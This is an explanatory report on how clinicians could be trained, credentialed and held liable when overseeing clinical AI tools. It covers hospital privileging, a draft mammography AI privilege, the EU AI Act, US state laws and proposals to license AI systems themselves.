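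From 27 June 2023, clinicians had to tick a box on the registration form confirming that they had done the training. They had to do this only once, at their first registration or next renewal after that date. Because registrations last three years, the rule had reached practically every continuing prescriber by the summer of 2026, without Congress having to wait for 50 states to act or for a generation of students to graduate.

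It also made compliance easy. Clinicians could add up shorter sessions and count courses they had taken years before. Those board-certified in addiction medicine were exempt, as were recent graduates whose schools had taught the subject for at least eight hours. No one had to pass a common test or show that they could treat a patient with addiction.

The training's effect on patients is hard to establish because the same legislation also abolished the waiver that clinicians had needed to prescribe buprenorphine, a drug for opioid addiction. In the following year, somewhat more clinicians prescribed it, but the number of patients receiving it barely changed. The training may have had benefits that those counts don't measure, such as safer prescribing of painkillers. Still, experience with the waiver gives some reason for doubt. Most doctors had to take an eight-hour course to get it, and many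 who did went on to treat few patients or none. They often lacked time, support from colleagues or confidence that insurers would pay, which a course could not provide.

An AI training mandate would have to be tied to something clinicians need, such as a registration or licence. DEA registration suited addiction training because its holders prescribe the drugs concerned, but no clinician needs a federal registration to use a chatbot. Congress could instead require AI training when doctors revalidate their enrolment in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, which they must do every five years. States could require it for licence renewal, and hospitals could require training for particular tools.

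Eight hours of training for each of the roughly one million US doctors would take eight million hours, equal to about 4,000 doctors working full time for a year. If they spent those hours listening to lectures and then ticked a box, experience with the addiction rule suggests that nearly all of them would comply and that few might practise differently.

The same eight hours could instead be used for a demanding test. At two minutes per output, a doctor would need about seven hours and 46 minutes to review 50 wrong outputs and the 183 correct ones needed to show a wrongful override rate below 2%. Educators would first have to write a different set of cases for each specialty. They would also have to decide what happens to an experienced doctor who fails.

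## Hospital privileges for using AI

A hospital can control a doctor's work more precisely than a licensing or specialty board can. It could let a radiologist read mammograms but withhold a particular AI system until the radiologist has trained on it and a colleague has reviewed some of the results. Hospitals already make such decisions through privileging, and surgical robots gave them long and sometimes difficult experience in applying it to a new technology.

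### How a doctor gets a privilege

The medical staff, the self-governing body of doctors who practise at a hospital, does most of the work. The process usually runs as follows:

1. The medical staff defines the privilege. It may be a broad "core" privilege, such as general surgery, or a special one for a riskier procedure.
2. It sets entry criteria for all applicants, such as a residency, a course and a minimum number of recent cases.
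3. The doctor applies. Administrators confirm the licence and training with the bodies that issued them, and search the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions.
4. The department chair and a credentials committee review the file, and the medical staff's executive committee makes a recommendation. The hospital's board then grants, limits or refuses the privilege.
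5. Colleagues evaluate the doctor's first cases by watching them or reviewing the records.
6. The hospital keeps collecting data on the doctor's performance.
7. Every two or three years, the board uses those data to decide whether to renew the privilege.

The board can also restrict or suspend a privilege at any time, and a doctor who objects can use the hospital's appeals process or sue, as ECRI's *Medical Staff Credentialing and Privileging* (2020) explains. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, holds the board ultimately accountable for the safety and quality of care.

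The early evaluation in step 5 matters most for a new technology. It applies to every newly requested privilege, and the hospital can't exempt anyone for board certification, experience or reputation, according to *Joint Commission Update 2026*, a presentation by Vargas, a member of the commission's staff.

Hospitals often do this badly. The commission found problems with medical staff standards in 973 of its 2,076 hospital surveys in 2025. Some hospitals had granted privileges without defined criteria. Others judged every doctor on the same generic data, such as length of stay and completion of records, which are of very little use for assessing a psychiatrist or a radiologist. Vargas also reports that contracted radiologists were reading scans for hospitals that had never granted them privileges. A hospital is poorly placed to judge how well its radiologists oversee software that reads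 scans if it can't judge how well they read scans themselves.

### What happened with surgical robots

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the da Vinci surgical robot for general keyhole surgery in 2000. Most practising surgeons had finished residency without using one, so each hospital had to decide how much training was enough. A typical surgeon took an online course, practised on a simulator, operated on animals or cadavers at a training centre, and did a few operations while an experienced robotic surgeon, called a proctor, watched. After that the surgeon could operate alone.

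Hospitals and surgeons disagreed about how many observed operations to require, and many hospitals settled on only a handful. *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* shows what could go wrong. In 2008 a urologist in Washington State removed an obese man's prostate with a da Vinci robot. He had done two such operations with a proctor, and this was his first without one. The manufacturer had advised surgeons not to choose obese patients for their early cases. The patient suffered serious complications. The manufacturer argued that warning the surgeon was enough, but in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that the company also had a duty to warn the hospital, which had bought the robot and decided who could use it.

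Research did not settle the minimum number of operations either. Published estimates of the learning curve for robotic prostate removal range from a few dozen operations to several hundred, largely because researchers measured different things. Surgeons get faster fairly soon, but they may keep improving for years at removing all the cancer. A high minimum would have protected patients from beginners but also kept out surgeons in small hospitals who rarely do the operation. Proctors were scarce at first, and the manufacturer often paid them. Olszyk warns hospitals against relying only on device makers to train their staff.

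Surgical educators later turned to simulation. In the Fundamentals of Robotic Surgery curriculum, trainees practise set tasks until they match a benchmark based on experts' performance. Training to a benchmark is a better model for AI oversight than counting cases.

Counting observed cases would work even worse for AI than it did for surgical robots. Every robotic operation shows how well the surgeon handles the robot, but a case read with AI shows whether a doctor catches errors only when the AI's output is wrong. If the system is 98% accurate, 25 observed cases would more likely than not include no errors. Hospitals granting privileges for AI therefore need to test doctors on cases with planted errors as well as observe them at work.

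### Which uses of AI would fit

Privileging works when the hospital can keep untrained people away from a tool, knows who used it, and can find out later whether they judged its output correctly. Some uses of AI meet all of these conditions and others meet none:

| Use of AI | Can the hospital restrict access? | Can it review one clinician's decisions? | Most suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance during an operation | Yes | Yes, from video and complications | Privilege |
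| Cancer detection on mammograms | Yes | Yes, from biopsies and follow-up | Privilege |
| Agent that renews prescriptions | Yes, by naming its supervisors | Yes, from its log | Privilege for supervisors |
| AI scribe | Yes, through the login | Only if it keeps recordings | Training before access |
| Sepsis alert | Not easily, as it reaches the whole ward | Partly, as several people may respond | Training for the ward |
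| Public chatbot | No | No | General training and rules on use |

Any doctor on a hospital's medical staff can order paracetamol, but a doctor who wants to sedate patients for procedures usually needs a specific privilege. A hospital could likewise require privileges only for the few AI tools where a misjudgement could do serious harm before anyone else noticed it.

Hospitals could require training, but not a privilege, before a doctor uses an AI scribe. They commonly do this for the electronic record, where new doctors must complete training before they get a login. Requiring training takes much less work than granting a privilege because no committee has to vote and no colleague has to evaluate the doctor's first cases. It also provides less assurance, since a doctor can finish the training and then sign every draft without reading it.

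Hospital privileges do not suit chatbots that are open to everyone, the kind of AI that has spread fastest among doctors. A hospital can block these chatbots on its own computers but not on a doctor's phone. If using one required a privilege, doctors without the privilege would probably keep using it and stop mentioning it, which would make supervision harder. Hospitals also don't grant privileges for looking things up in a textbook, and many doctors use OpenEvidence as a faster textbook.

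### The surgeons' proposal

The fullest case for tying credentials to particular AI tools is in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES). Its starting point is that a surgeon adopting an AI system has to learn the system's limits and likely biases, how to interpret its output, and when to override it, while a surgeon adopting an ordinary instrument mainly has to learn new movements.

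They give examples of what can happen otherwise. A surgeon might apply a risk score meant for planned hernia repairs to an emergency trauma patient. Another might feel sure of the anatomy, dismiss a correct warning from the software, and cut the common bile duct. A short course could correct the first surgeon's misunderstanding of what the tool is for, but it may not do much to stop the second from wrongly overriding the software.

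Hashimoto and colleagues think experience with AI consists less of repeated practice than of certified training in how the tool fails, because surgeons often cannot examine a model's reasoning. That seems only partly right. Doctors do need to be told about failures too rare to notice in their own work. But experience helped the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, even though nobody had trained them on the supposed AI product, and the Pakistani physicians often followed wrong advice despite their course.

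The white paper's most original argument concerns informed consent, the rule that doctors must tell patients what they need to know to decide about treatment. The paper argues that surgeons should already disclose their training and experience with any AI they will use, but "experience" is vague. A surgeon and a patient may honestly disagree about whether using a tool 12 times counts. If hospitals required certification for each tool, surgeons could disclose whether they have the certificate, and disclosure would become an "objective, binary confirmation of competence".

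A patient harmed in an operation that used AI could then have a claim against a surgeon who had not disclosed being uncertified, even if the surgeon had operated with proper skill. Hashimoto and colleagues tentatively suggest that the arrangement may help patients, who would learn something that matters to them, as well as surgeons and hospitals, who would have a clear standard to point to if sued.

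A certificate would be easier to check than a claim of experience, but it would not show how competent the holder is. Two surgeons could hold the same certificate even if one catches 80% of an AI tool's errors and the other catches 45%. A patient who hears that both are certified would not learn about this difference, and may feel more reassured.

The legal argument is also uncertain because US courts disagree about whether surgeons must disclose their inexperience. In *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996), Wisconsin's supreme court allowed a jury to hear evidence that a surgeon had overstated his experience with a difficult brain operation. Pennsylvania's supreme court held in *Duttry v. Patterson* (2001) that a surgeon's experience was irrelevant to informed consent. Certifying surgeons to use AI does not resolve this disagreement. Patients who sue over consent generally also have to show that they,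 or a reasonable person, would have refused the treatment if they had known the undisclosed fact. That may be hard to show if the surgeon failed to disclose only that they had no certificate for software that outlined the bile duct on a screen.

### Cost, updates and blame

A separate credential for every AI tool would take a lot of staff time. A hospital with 600 doctors who each use five tools would have 3,000 combinations of doctor and tool. If colleagues reviewed the first ten cases for each combination, at five minutes per case, the reviews would take 2,500 hours. The hospital could not excuse even its experts, because the Joint Commission's rule on new privileges allows no exemptions.

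Olszyk advises hospitals to replace "laundry lists" of narrow privileges with core privileges. A separate privilege for each AI product would create another such list. A hospital could instead grant one privilege for reading images with AI and add a short module for each product. That would reduce the number of applications, but a doctor who is good at checking one product may be worse at checking another.

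Small hospitals would still struggle. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that many hospitals lack the money and technical staff to oversee AI alone, and suggest that they work with specialty societies. A society could write the training and collect the test cases once for the whole country, and each hospital would then review its own doctors' first cases. Hospitals already rely on specialty boards in a similar way. But a society that sold the certificates would gain from a rule requiring them, so hospitals should ask for evidence that certified doctors catch more errors.

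Updates are a harder problem because surgeons could use the same generation of robot for years, whereas an AI developer may change its model several times between renewals of privileges. The FDA lets a manufacturer agree a plan in advance for certain changes and then make them without a new submission for each one. This gets improvements to patients sooner, but a surgeon certified in January might be overseeing a different model by June. The surgeon might then have to tell patients which version the certificate covers and which version is now in use, instead of giving a yes-or-no disclosure.

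A certificate could also move blame onto the clinician. If an AI system makes a serious error, its developer and the hospital can both point out that the surgeon had completed training on that kind of failure. Judges have tended to hold doctors responsible for relying on faulty software or guidelines, and Hashimoto and colleagues note that vendors may use contracts to pass their own risk to hospitals. The white paper holds developers responsible for defective design and for failing to warn, and hospitals for failing to vet, maintain and monitor what they deploy, but the surgeon's certificate is much simpler evidence to present in court than a history of missed software audits.

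Under American Medical Association (AMA) policy, liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and prevent harm. Anyone who mandates a system in a way that stops others from reducing the risk should bear all of the liability. Hospitals could apply this principle by listing their own duties beside the doctor's when they grant privileges to use AI. It would then be fair to hold a doctor responsible for missing a failure covered in training, and the hospital would be responsible for a failure it knew about but left out of the training.

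Some of the white paper's other proposals would reduce the need for certificates. Hashimoto and colleagues want developers to build in limits, so that a tool trained on patients with Crohn's disease could not be used for patients with ulcerative colitis, a similar condition. They also suggest that each hospital keep a list of approved AI tools, like its list of approved drugs, under a chief health AI officer. Other staff would monitor how doctors use the tools, as clinical pharmacists monitor prescribing. A software limit works even if a doctor has forgotten the course, but it cannot help when the tool gives a wrong output for the right kind of patient.

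### What hospitals are asked to do now

The American Medical Association (AMA) section for hospital medical staffs has considered a different approach, in which doctors would review the results of using AI without anyone needing a new credential. Matthew Gold's Resolution 5, published by the AMA as *Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence* (2026), asked the AMA to recommend that every hospital hold regular meetings led by physicians. The doctors would review the outcomes of all patients whose care had involved AI recommendations since the last meeting, along with proposed treatment and any delayed effects of earlier care.

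The committee that examined the resolution heard strong support for it but objected to prescribing a timetable, such as weekly or monthly meetings. It proposed that medical staffs include physician reviews of all AI recommendations that affect patient care, according to the American Medical Association's *Preliminary Report of the Organized Medical Staff Section Reference Committee* (2026). The Organized Medical Staff Section sent the resolution straight to the AMA's House of Delegates for its June meeting, according to the American Medical Association's *2026 OMSS Annual Meeting highlights* (2026). At that meeting, the delegates adopted new policies to keep AI under physician oversight, Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026) reports, but it is unclear whether Resolution 5 was among them.

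The weak point in both versions is that they cover "all" cases AI influenced. If AI influenced the care of 200 patients a day, a monthly meeting would have about 6,000 cases to discuss, which would take 200 hours at two minutes each. It would be feasible to review serious incidents, cases in which the doctor and the AI disagreed, and a random sample of the rest, and this would probably find most recurring problems. It could also supply the data that hospitals need for continuing review of each doctor, which Resolution 5 does not ask for.

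The Joint Commission has approached AI mainly by advising hospitals as organisations. On 17 September 2025, it issued guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which develops good practice for AI in healthcare (Coalition for Health AI, 2025). In the guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, they ask hospitals to train each tool's users according to their roles and to document how they will do so. Users should know where to find information about the tool and the hospital's policies. Hospitals should also decide which tools require training before use and which require repeat training, and should consider teaching all staff the basics of AI.

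The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance does not mention privileges, set a number of training hours or recommend that hospitals test whether training worked. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues point out in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that it is also voluntary. The two organisations plan a voluntary certification programme, but it will certify hospitals rather than doctors. The guidance is more useful on updates. It recommends that vendors tell hospitals about changes to a model so that hospitals can make an unscheduled check of its performance. A hospital could use the same notice to decide whether its doctors need retraining.

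The commission's binding standards for medical staffs do not appear to mention AI. The Joint Commission (2025) rewrote its hospital requirements, effective January 2026, and according to Vargas cut their number from 1,551 to 774. The new medical staff chapter has headings for privileging, performance monitoring, continuing education and telehealth, but none for AI. In *Behind the Bylaws*, a lawyer's account of the changes, Martin (2026) concludes that the core expectations of medical staffs have not changed.

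Hospitals can act without an AI standard from the commission. The medical staff writes its own criteria for privileges, so it could require training on an AI tool now. But surveyors have no AI standard to cite against a hospital that requires nothing, and hospitals that fail to collect basic data on their radiologists are unlikely to do more voluntarily.

The National Association Medical Staff Services represents the people who process doctors' applications. Its 2026 AI toolkit covers how credentialing staff use AI in their own work, not whether applicants can oversee a diagnostic tool, but both can require someone to notice what AI has left out. In *Johnson v. Misericordia Community Hospital* (1981), which Olszyk describes, a surgeon whose privileges other hospitals had suspended or refused left a patient with a paralysed leg. If AI summarised such a surgeon's file and left out the suspension,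 an administrator would have to notice the omission, just as a doctor must notice a missing allergy in an AI-drafted note.

### A draft privilege

The following rule is an illustration that no hospital has adopted. It covers one imaginary product, software that marks suspected cancers on screening mammograms, at a hospital where a single radiologist reads each mammogram. The numbers are starting points that a hospital would need to test with its own radiologists.

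| Part of the privilege | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| Scope | The radiologist may read screening mammograms with the software on. The radiologist makes every decision to recall or clear a patient. The privilege excludes kinds of patient on whom nobody has tested the software. |
| Eligibility | The radiologist already holds breast imaging privileges, meets the federal minimum of 960 mammograms in two years, and reads a set of 60 mammograms without AI to the department's usual standard. |
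| Training | The radiologist spends two hours on how the software performs and where it fails, then reads 100 practice cases. The software is wrong in 20 of them: it misses ten cancers and marks ten healthy breasts. The radiologist sees the right answers afterwards. |
| First cases | For the first 200 patients, the radiologist records an opinion before seeing the marks. A colleague rereads every case in which the radiologist and the software disagreed, and 50 in which they agreed. |
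| Continuing review | Every six months the department reports the radiologist's recall rate, cancers found, marked cancers dismissed and unmarked cancers found. Each year the radiologist reads 40 new test cases, half of them with wrong marks. |
| Small change to the software | The hospital tells all users what has changed. |
| New or retrained model | The hospital first runs it on 500 past mammograms with known outcomes. If its errors have changed, users read 20 new practice cases before it goes live. |
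| Unannounced change or worse performance | The hospital turns the software off. Radiologists keep their privileges and read without it. |

The eligibility rule follows AMA policy, which defines a qualified human overseer as a licensed physician who can provide the same service without AI. Radiologists are tested without AI because they could otherwise qualify simply by agreeing with good software. A colleague rereads some of the cases in which the radiologist and the software agreed, because a cancer that both missed would not show up as a disagreement.

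The annual test is necessary because ordinary work provides too little evidence of whether a radiologist can find cancers that the software misses. A radiologist who reads 2,000 screening mammograms a year might see 12 patients with cancer. If the software missed one cancer in ten, only about one patient a year would provide that evidence. Even the 20 wrong marks in the annual test are too few to justify taking away a privilege, so the department should respond to a poor result by offering more practice and reviewing the radiologist's other data.

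A hospital that took away a doctor's privilege to use AI for more than 30 days because of concerns about competence would have to report it to the National Practitioner Data Bank, and every hospital where the doctor later applied would see the report. Colleagues may therefore hesitate to fail anyone. This is one reason for the draft to have hospitals turn off the software, rather than restrict doctors' privileges, when the software gets worse.

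Hospitals depend on vendors to follow the rules on updates, because they cannot test a new model unless they know it has been installed. The purchase contract would need to require the vendor to announce each update and let the hospital keep the old version until testing is complete. A large hospital group could probably insist on both terms, but a rural hospital with one radiologist might have to accept the vendor's standard contract.

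## Laws that require a human reviewer

Hospitals can mostly choose whether to train doctors on an AI tool, but legislators increasingly require a person to check its output. According to a count cited by KFF, legislatures in 30 US states passed 115 AI-related measures in 2026, and human oversight in healthcare was among the most common subjects. The European Union has the most detailed rules. Most of these laws specify when a human must be involved, but very few include requirements for what that person must be able to do.

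### The EU AI Act

The AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include most AI in medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale, such as software that analyzes scans. An AI scribe that only drafts notes is usually not considered high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies that develop high-risk systems to design each one so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Those people must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Few laws mention automation bias, but awareness is a weak requirement. The Pakistani physicians who followed planted errors had taken a course on judging AI output critically, and a developer might satisfy this part of Article 14 with a warning in the manual.

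Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for reducing automation bias unevenly between developers and the organisations that use their systems. The developer has the explicit duty, although the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist reads in an hour.

Article 14 normally requires two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. The Act does not require this double confirmation for a diagnosis.

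The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems, including hospitals, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". No other law in this section comes as close to a competence requirement. It also covers more than knowledge, since a junior doctor who is not allowed to overrule the software lacks authority, and one with no time to check it arguably lacks support.

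But the Act does not define "necessary", so one hospital could test its radiologists on planted errors while another could accept a specialist qualification. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that organisations tend to point to an organisational chart as proof of competent oversight. A chart shows who is responsible for checking the AI, but not whether they can do it.

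Article 4, on AI literacy, covers all AI systems, so it is the only one of the three that applies to scribes and chatbots. It has applied since February 2025, but the amendment in force since 27 July 2026 weakened it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the old and new wording. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Now they must take measures to "support the development" of it, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the stricter duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened small ones in particular.

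That argument is reasonable for a bakery with a chatbot but much weaker for a hospital. The change may also affect how people read Article 26. The German technology association VDE uses Article 4 to interpret "competence" in Article 26, but Article 4 no longer sets a level of competence. Article 26 is probably better read as setting its own, higher standard for high-risk systems, since it still requires the *necessary* competence.

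### When the European rules reach medical devices

The same amendment postponed the high-risk rules, including Articles 14 and 26. For AI in medical devices, they now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. For the uses that the Act lists separately in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, they apply from 2 December 2027. Annex III also includes emergency patient triage, so triage software that is also a medical device seems to fall under both dates.

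Many products will be exempt for longer, because the European Union regulation applies its high-risk rules to a system already on the market only if the system's design changes significantly after the relevant date. A private clinic that buys mammography software in July 2028 might therefore never have to follow Article 26 for that product. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change, and this deadline may affect many public hospitals.

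The rules for devices could still change before 2028. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where device law already gives equivalent protection, and it can then limit some of the Act's requirements, including Article 14 but not Article 26. A larger change is also possible. In late 2025 the Commission proposed taking medical devices out of the high-risk requirements altogether. Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* explains that the Council and the European Parliament declined to do so in the 2026 amendment. However, the industry body MedTech Europe now sees the separate revision of the device rules as the place to pursue its concerns.

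If that succeeded, doctors would still have to catch a model's errors but would have less information about where to look. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Simplification or Back to Square One* argues that ordinary device instructions cover intended purpose and performance but include little about automation bias or how a model's accuracy can decline.

### State laws in the United States

Texas has one of the broadest review rules. Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, lets a practitioner use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations if the practitioner acts within the scope of their licence, tells patients about the AI, and reviews all records created with it. The review must be consistent with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records.

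Those standards concern whether a record is complete, timely and legible, so they are a poor guide to whether a diagnosis is right. The law does not define how thorough a review must be or require training in AI. A doctor could comply by reading each draft through once without comparing it with the patient's chart, but would then miss any omission that the text did not reveal.

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows health insurers to use AI when reviewing requests for treatment, but bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" may make that decision, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

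This rule requires reviewers to be qualified in medicine, but not in AI. A cardiologist reviewing a request for a heart procedure would qualify, even if they agreed with nearly every denial the software suggested. The duty to consider the individual patient is probably more useful. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 denials that an algorithm had flagged. Cigna disputed the account. Nobody could read a patient's history in that time, so a regulator could find a breach of the California rule from the insurer's logs alone.

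Another California law, Assembly Bill 3030, gives clinics an incentive to review AI-written messages. Clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters must say so in the message, unless a licensed or certified professional has read and reviewed it. A quick glance may be enough to qualify for this exemption, and without the notice, patients have one less reason to question the message.

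| Law | What a person must do | What qualifies that person | Training in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Oversee each high-risk system | Necessary competence, training, authority and support | Required, with no set content or test |
| Texas SB 1188 | Review records created with AI | A licence | None |
| California SB 1120 | Decide on medical necessity | A licence and competence in the clinical issue | None |
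| California AB 3030 | Review AI-written messages, or leave the notice in | A licence or certificate | None |

Newer laws mostly extend the same approach. KFF reports that in 2026 eight states limited insurers' ability to rely solely on AI to refuse or reduce coverage, and at least five restricted AI in mental health care, generally by requiring a licensed human to provide therapy. California also passed a law requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI. This protects doctors' authority to disagree with the software, but they also need to be able to judge when they should.

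Federal law regulates some software less because a human can review its output. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises clinicians does not count as a medical device if it meets certain conditions, including that the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Act does not require evidence that clinicians actually do so.

### The United Kingdom

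British regulators rely mainly on general professional duties. The General Medical Council does not appear to have a separate standard for AI oversight. It expects doctors who use AI to follow its ordinary guidance by working within their competence, keeping their skills up to date and taking responsibility for their decisions. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates AI products that count as medical devices, not the doctors who use them. NHS England's guidance on AI scribes tells organisations to train users and have them check the output. A doctor's yearly appraisal could cover AI oversight, but revalidation does not require a test of it.

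### What a court asks

When legislators don't define competence, judges and juries may later have to decide whether a review was good enough. A patient who sues a doctor must generally show that the doctor's care fell below the professional standard and that this caused the injury. Santangelo and colleagues describe the question as what a reasonably competent practitioner would have done with the information and resources available. The AI's advice is one piece of that information, and following it is not a defence in itself.

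The result depends heavily on whether the AI recommended the usual treatment. The legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked through the combinations in *JAMA* in 2019. Four of them involve an injured patient:

| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Doctor's likely position in court |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care, but wrong for this patient | Follows it | Fairly safe, since most doctors would have done the same |
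| Unusual care, and wrong | Follows it | Exposed |
| Usual care, and right | Rejects it | Exposed |
| Unusual care, but right | Rejects it | Fairly safe, at least for now |

The safest course for a doctor is therefore to provide usual care whatever the AI recommends. A doctor can do that without knowing how to judge AI output, and patients lose the benefit whenever the AI's unusual advice is better. This could change. Santangelo and colleagues note that courts might eventually fault doctors for not using a validated tool that guidelines have adopted.

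Juries may add another incentive. In Bernstein and colleagues (2025), mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed an abnormality, and they sided with the patient more often if AI had flagged it than if AI had missed it too. A radiologist who worried mainly about lawsuits would call back patients the software had flagged, including healthy ones, and would have less reason to search for cancers it had not flagged. Readers in the British eye-tracking study already did badly on cancers the software had not flagged.

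### What the AMA proposes

In the American Medical Association's (AMA) 2026 survey, clear liability rules ranked highest among the regulatory actions that doctors thought necessary for trust in AI. The AMA has since proposed a framework for clinical AI liability. In November its delegates backed legal protection for doctors who reject AI advice and vendor liability for defective products. According to the Russian news site Vesti.ru, citing an Axios report, the AMA also wants institutions that require staff to use AI to share liability.

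The protection for refusals might offset some of the pressure to follow the software, but neither measure clearly covers the most common failure of oversight, which is a doctor accepting a wrong answer. A system that is 98% accurate, and whose maker honestly reports that figure, may not be defective when it gives a wrong answer, and a doctor who accepts the answer has not refused to follow the software. The ordinary rules of negligence would therefore still apply.

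### Whether fear of lawsuits can replace a test

Opponents of new requirements could argue that liability for mistakes already gives doctors every reason to learn oversight. The American Medical Association's *Do these 5 things to ensure AI is used ethically, safely* similarly warns doctors that they can be liable for decisions informed by AI and urges them to acquire the skills to assess it. Liability has advantages over a test because it applies to every tool and specialty, and nobody has to rewrite it when a model changes.

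However, lawsuits are rare. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined hospital records from New York in 1984, found that fewer than 2% of patients injured through negligence filed a claim. At that rate, a doctor whose oversight failures injured one patient a year could expect at most about one claim every 50 years. Claims also depend on the size of the damages, not the number of mistakes. Santangelo and colleagues report that obstetrics accounted for 11% of clinical negligence claims in England in 2025/26 but 55% of their value. An obstetrician therefore has much more reason to fear missing a warning of fetal distress than a family doctor has to fear signing slightly wrong notes every day.

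The legal standard is a further problem because it depends largely on what other doctors do. Even the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. A radiologist who missed the same kind of error could argue that most competent colleagues would have missed it too. Courts seldom demand more than a profession demands of itself, though Washington State's supreme court did in *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a case about glaucoma testing. Fear of lawsuits may therefore push weak reviewers towards the average but leave that average too low.

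Liability would do more to improve training if it worked through insurers and hospitals. Malpractice insurers commonly discount premiums for doctors who take risk-management courses, and could do the same for those who pass an oversight test. Hospitals that expected to pay damages for poor training would have a reason to measure whether it worked. Both approaches would still require someone to write the test.

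### Reviewers who take the blame

A more basic objection is that a reviewer may take the blame without a real chance to prevent the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* (2026), a former independent medical examiner in Texas argues that a proper review requires a method, access to the patient's files, time to read them and the power to reach a different conclusion. Doctors who are given a finished note to sign get "a reviewer's liability" without those conditions. Vendors' terms of service can make this worse if the doctor has agreed that the judgement was the doctor's alone.

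Defenders of human review reply that each party should be responsible for what it controls. The AMA's framework for agentic AI takes this approach, according to Kallur. A proposal in *AI liability*, from Becker's Hospital Review, would make developers responsible for design and known limitations, health systems for local testing and training, and clinicians for checking in proportion to the risk. Santangelo and colleagues likewise think the institution may be chiefly responsible if it introduced a system without adequate training, staffing or monitoring.

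The reply is right about how blame should fall, but a signature is easier to prove in court than a shortage of time. Suppose a clinic gives a doctor 15 minutes to approve 20 AI-drafted messages, and checking each one against the chart takes two minutes. The doctor can properly check only seven. If the eighth contains a dangerous error, the clinic's schedule explains the failure better than the doctor's carelessness, but the injured patient's lawyer would need the schedule and the system's logs to prove it. Article 26 requires European hospitals to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, but patients often sue much later.

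The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will help somewhat, but it does not give doctors more time to check the AI's work. It treats software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defective AI injures a patient, the manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the patient by showing that a doctor should have caught the error. The patient must still establish a defect, though courts can presume one in some circumstances, and national law still governs the doctor's own fault.

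## Proposals to give AI systems clinical credentials of their own

Every measure described so far is meant to ensure that a person can catch an AI system's mistakes. Regulators could instead qualify the AI system itself by testing it, letting it work under supervision, and expanding or withdrawing its authority based on its record. Some physicians and legal scholars propose doing this through a licence much like a doctor's, and Utah is testing parts of the idea with acne patients.

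### A licence for software

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) starts from a gap in device law. The FDA has mostly cleared AI tools that do one narrow task, but a general model can help with many. One company may build the model, another may fine-tune it, and others may add plug-ins, so it is unclear who is responsible for the result. At the time, Congress was considering the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, which would let AI systems prescribe drugs without human approval.

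Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes a proposal for licensing clinical AI. A company that wanted its model to manage high blood pressure, for example, would first put the model through national examinations in defined competencies, then through a supervised pilot at an accredited health system, the equivalent of a residency. The licence would specify what the model may do, for which patients and how independently. Each hospital's AI committee would grant local privileges within those limits and could switch the model off if its results fell below a threshold. Every year the company would run updated tests and report clinical results. Regulators could respond to complaints by putting the model on probation, requiring a patch or suspending the licence.

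Ideally, a new federal board would run the system. The FDA would still assess models before they went on the market, so that developers would not have to apply to 50 states, and state medical boards could handle discipline. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable while a model had a restricted licence or did riskier work. The developer would become liable as the model gained autonomy, so doctors would be less likely to take the blame for decisions they had never seen.

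Some parts of medical licensing would work less well for AI systems than for doctors. A medical examination can sample a few hundred topics because a person who answers those questions well usually knows the related material too. That inference is weaker for a model, which may have been trained on similar questions and may still fail on an easy case. A yearly retest is also less suitable for software that changes several times a year. Suspending a popular model's licence would disrupt care more than suspending one doctor's, because all the model's patients would return to doctors on the same day, and those doctors would need to have kept their skills.

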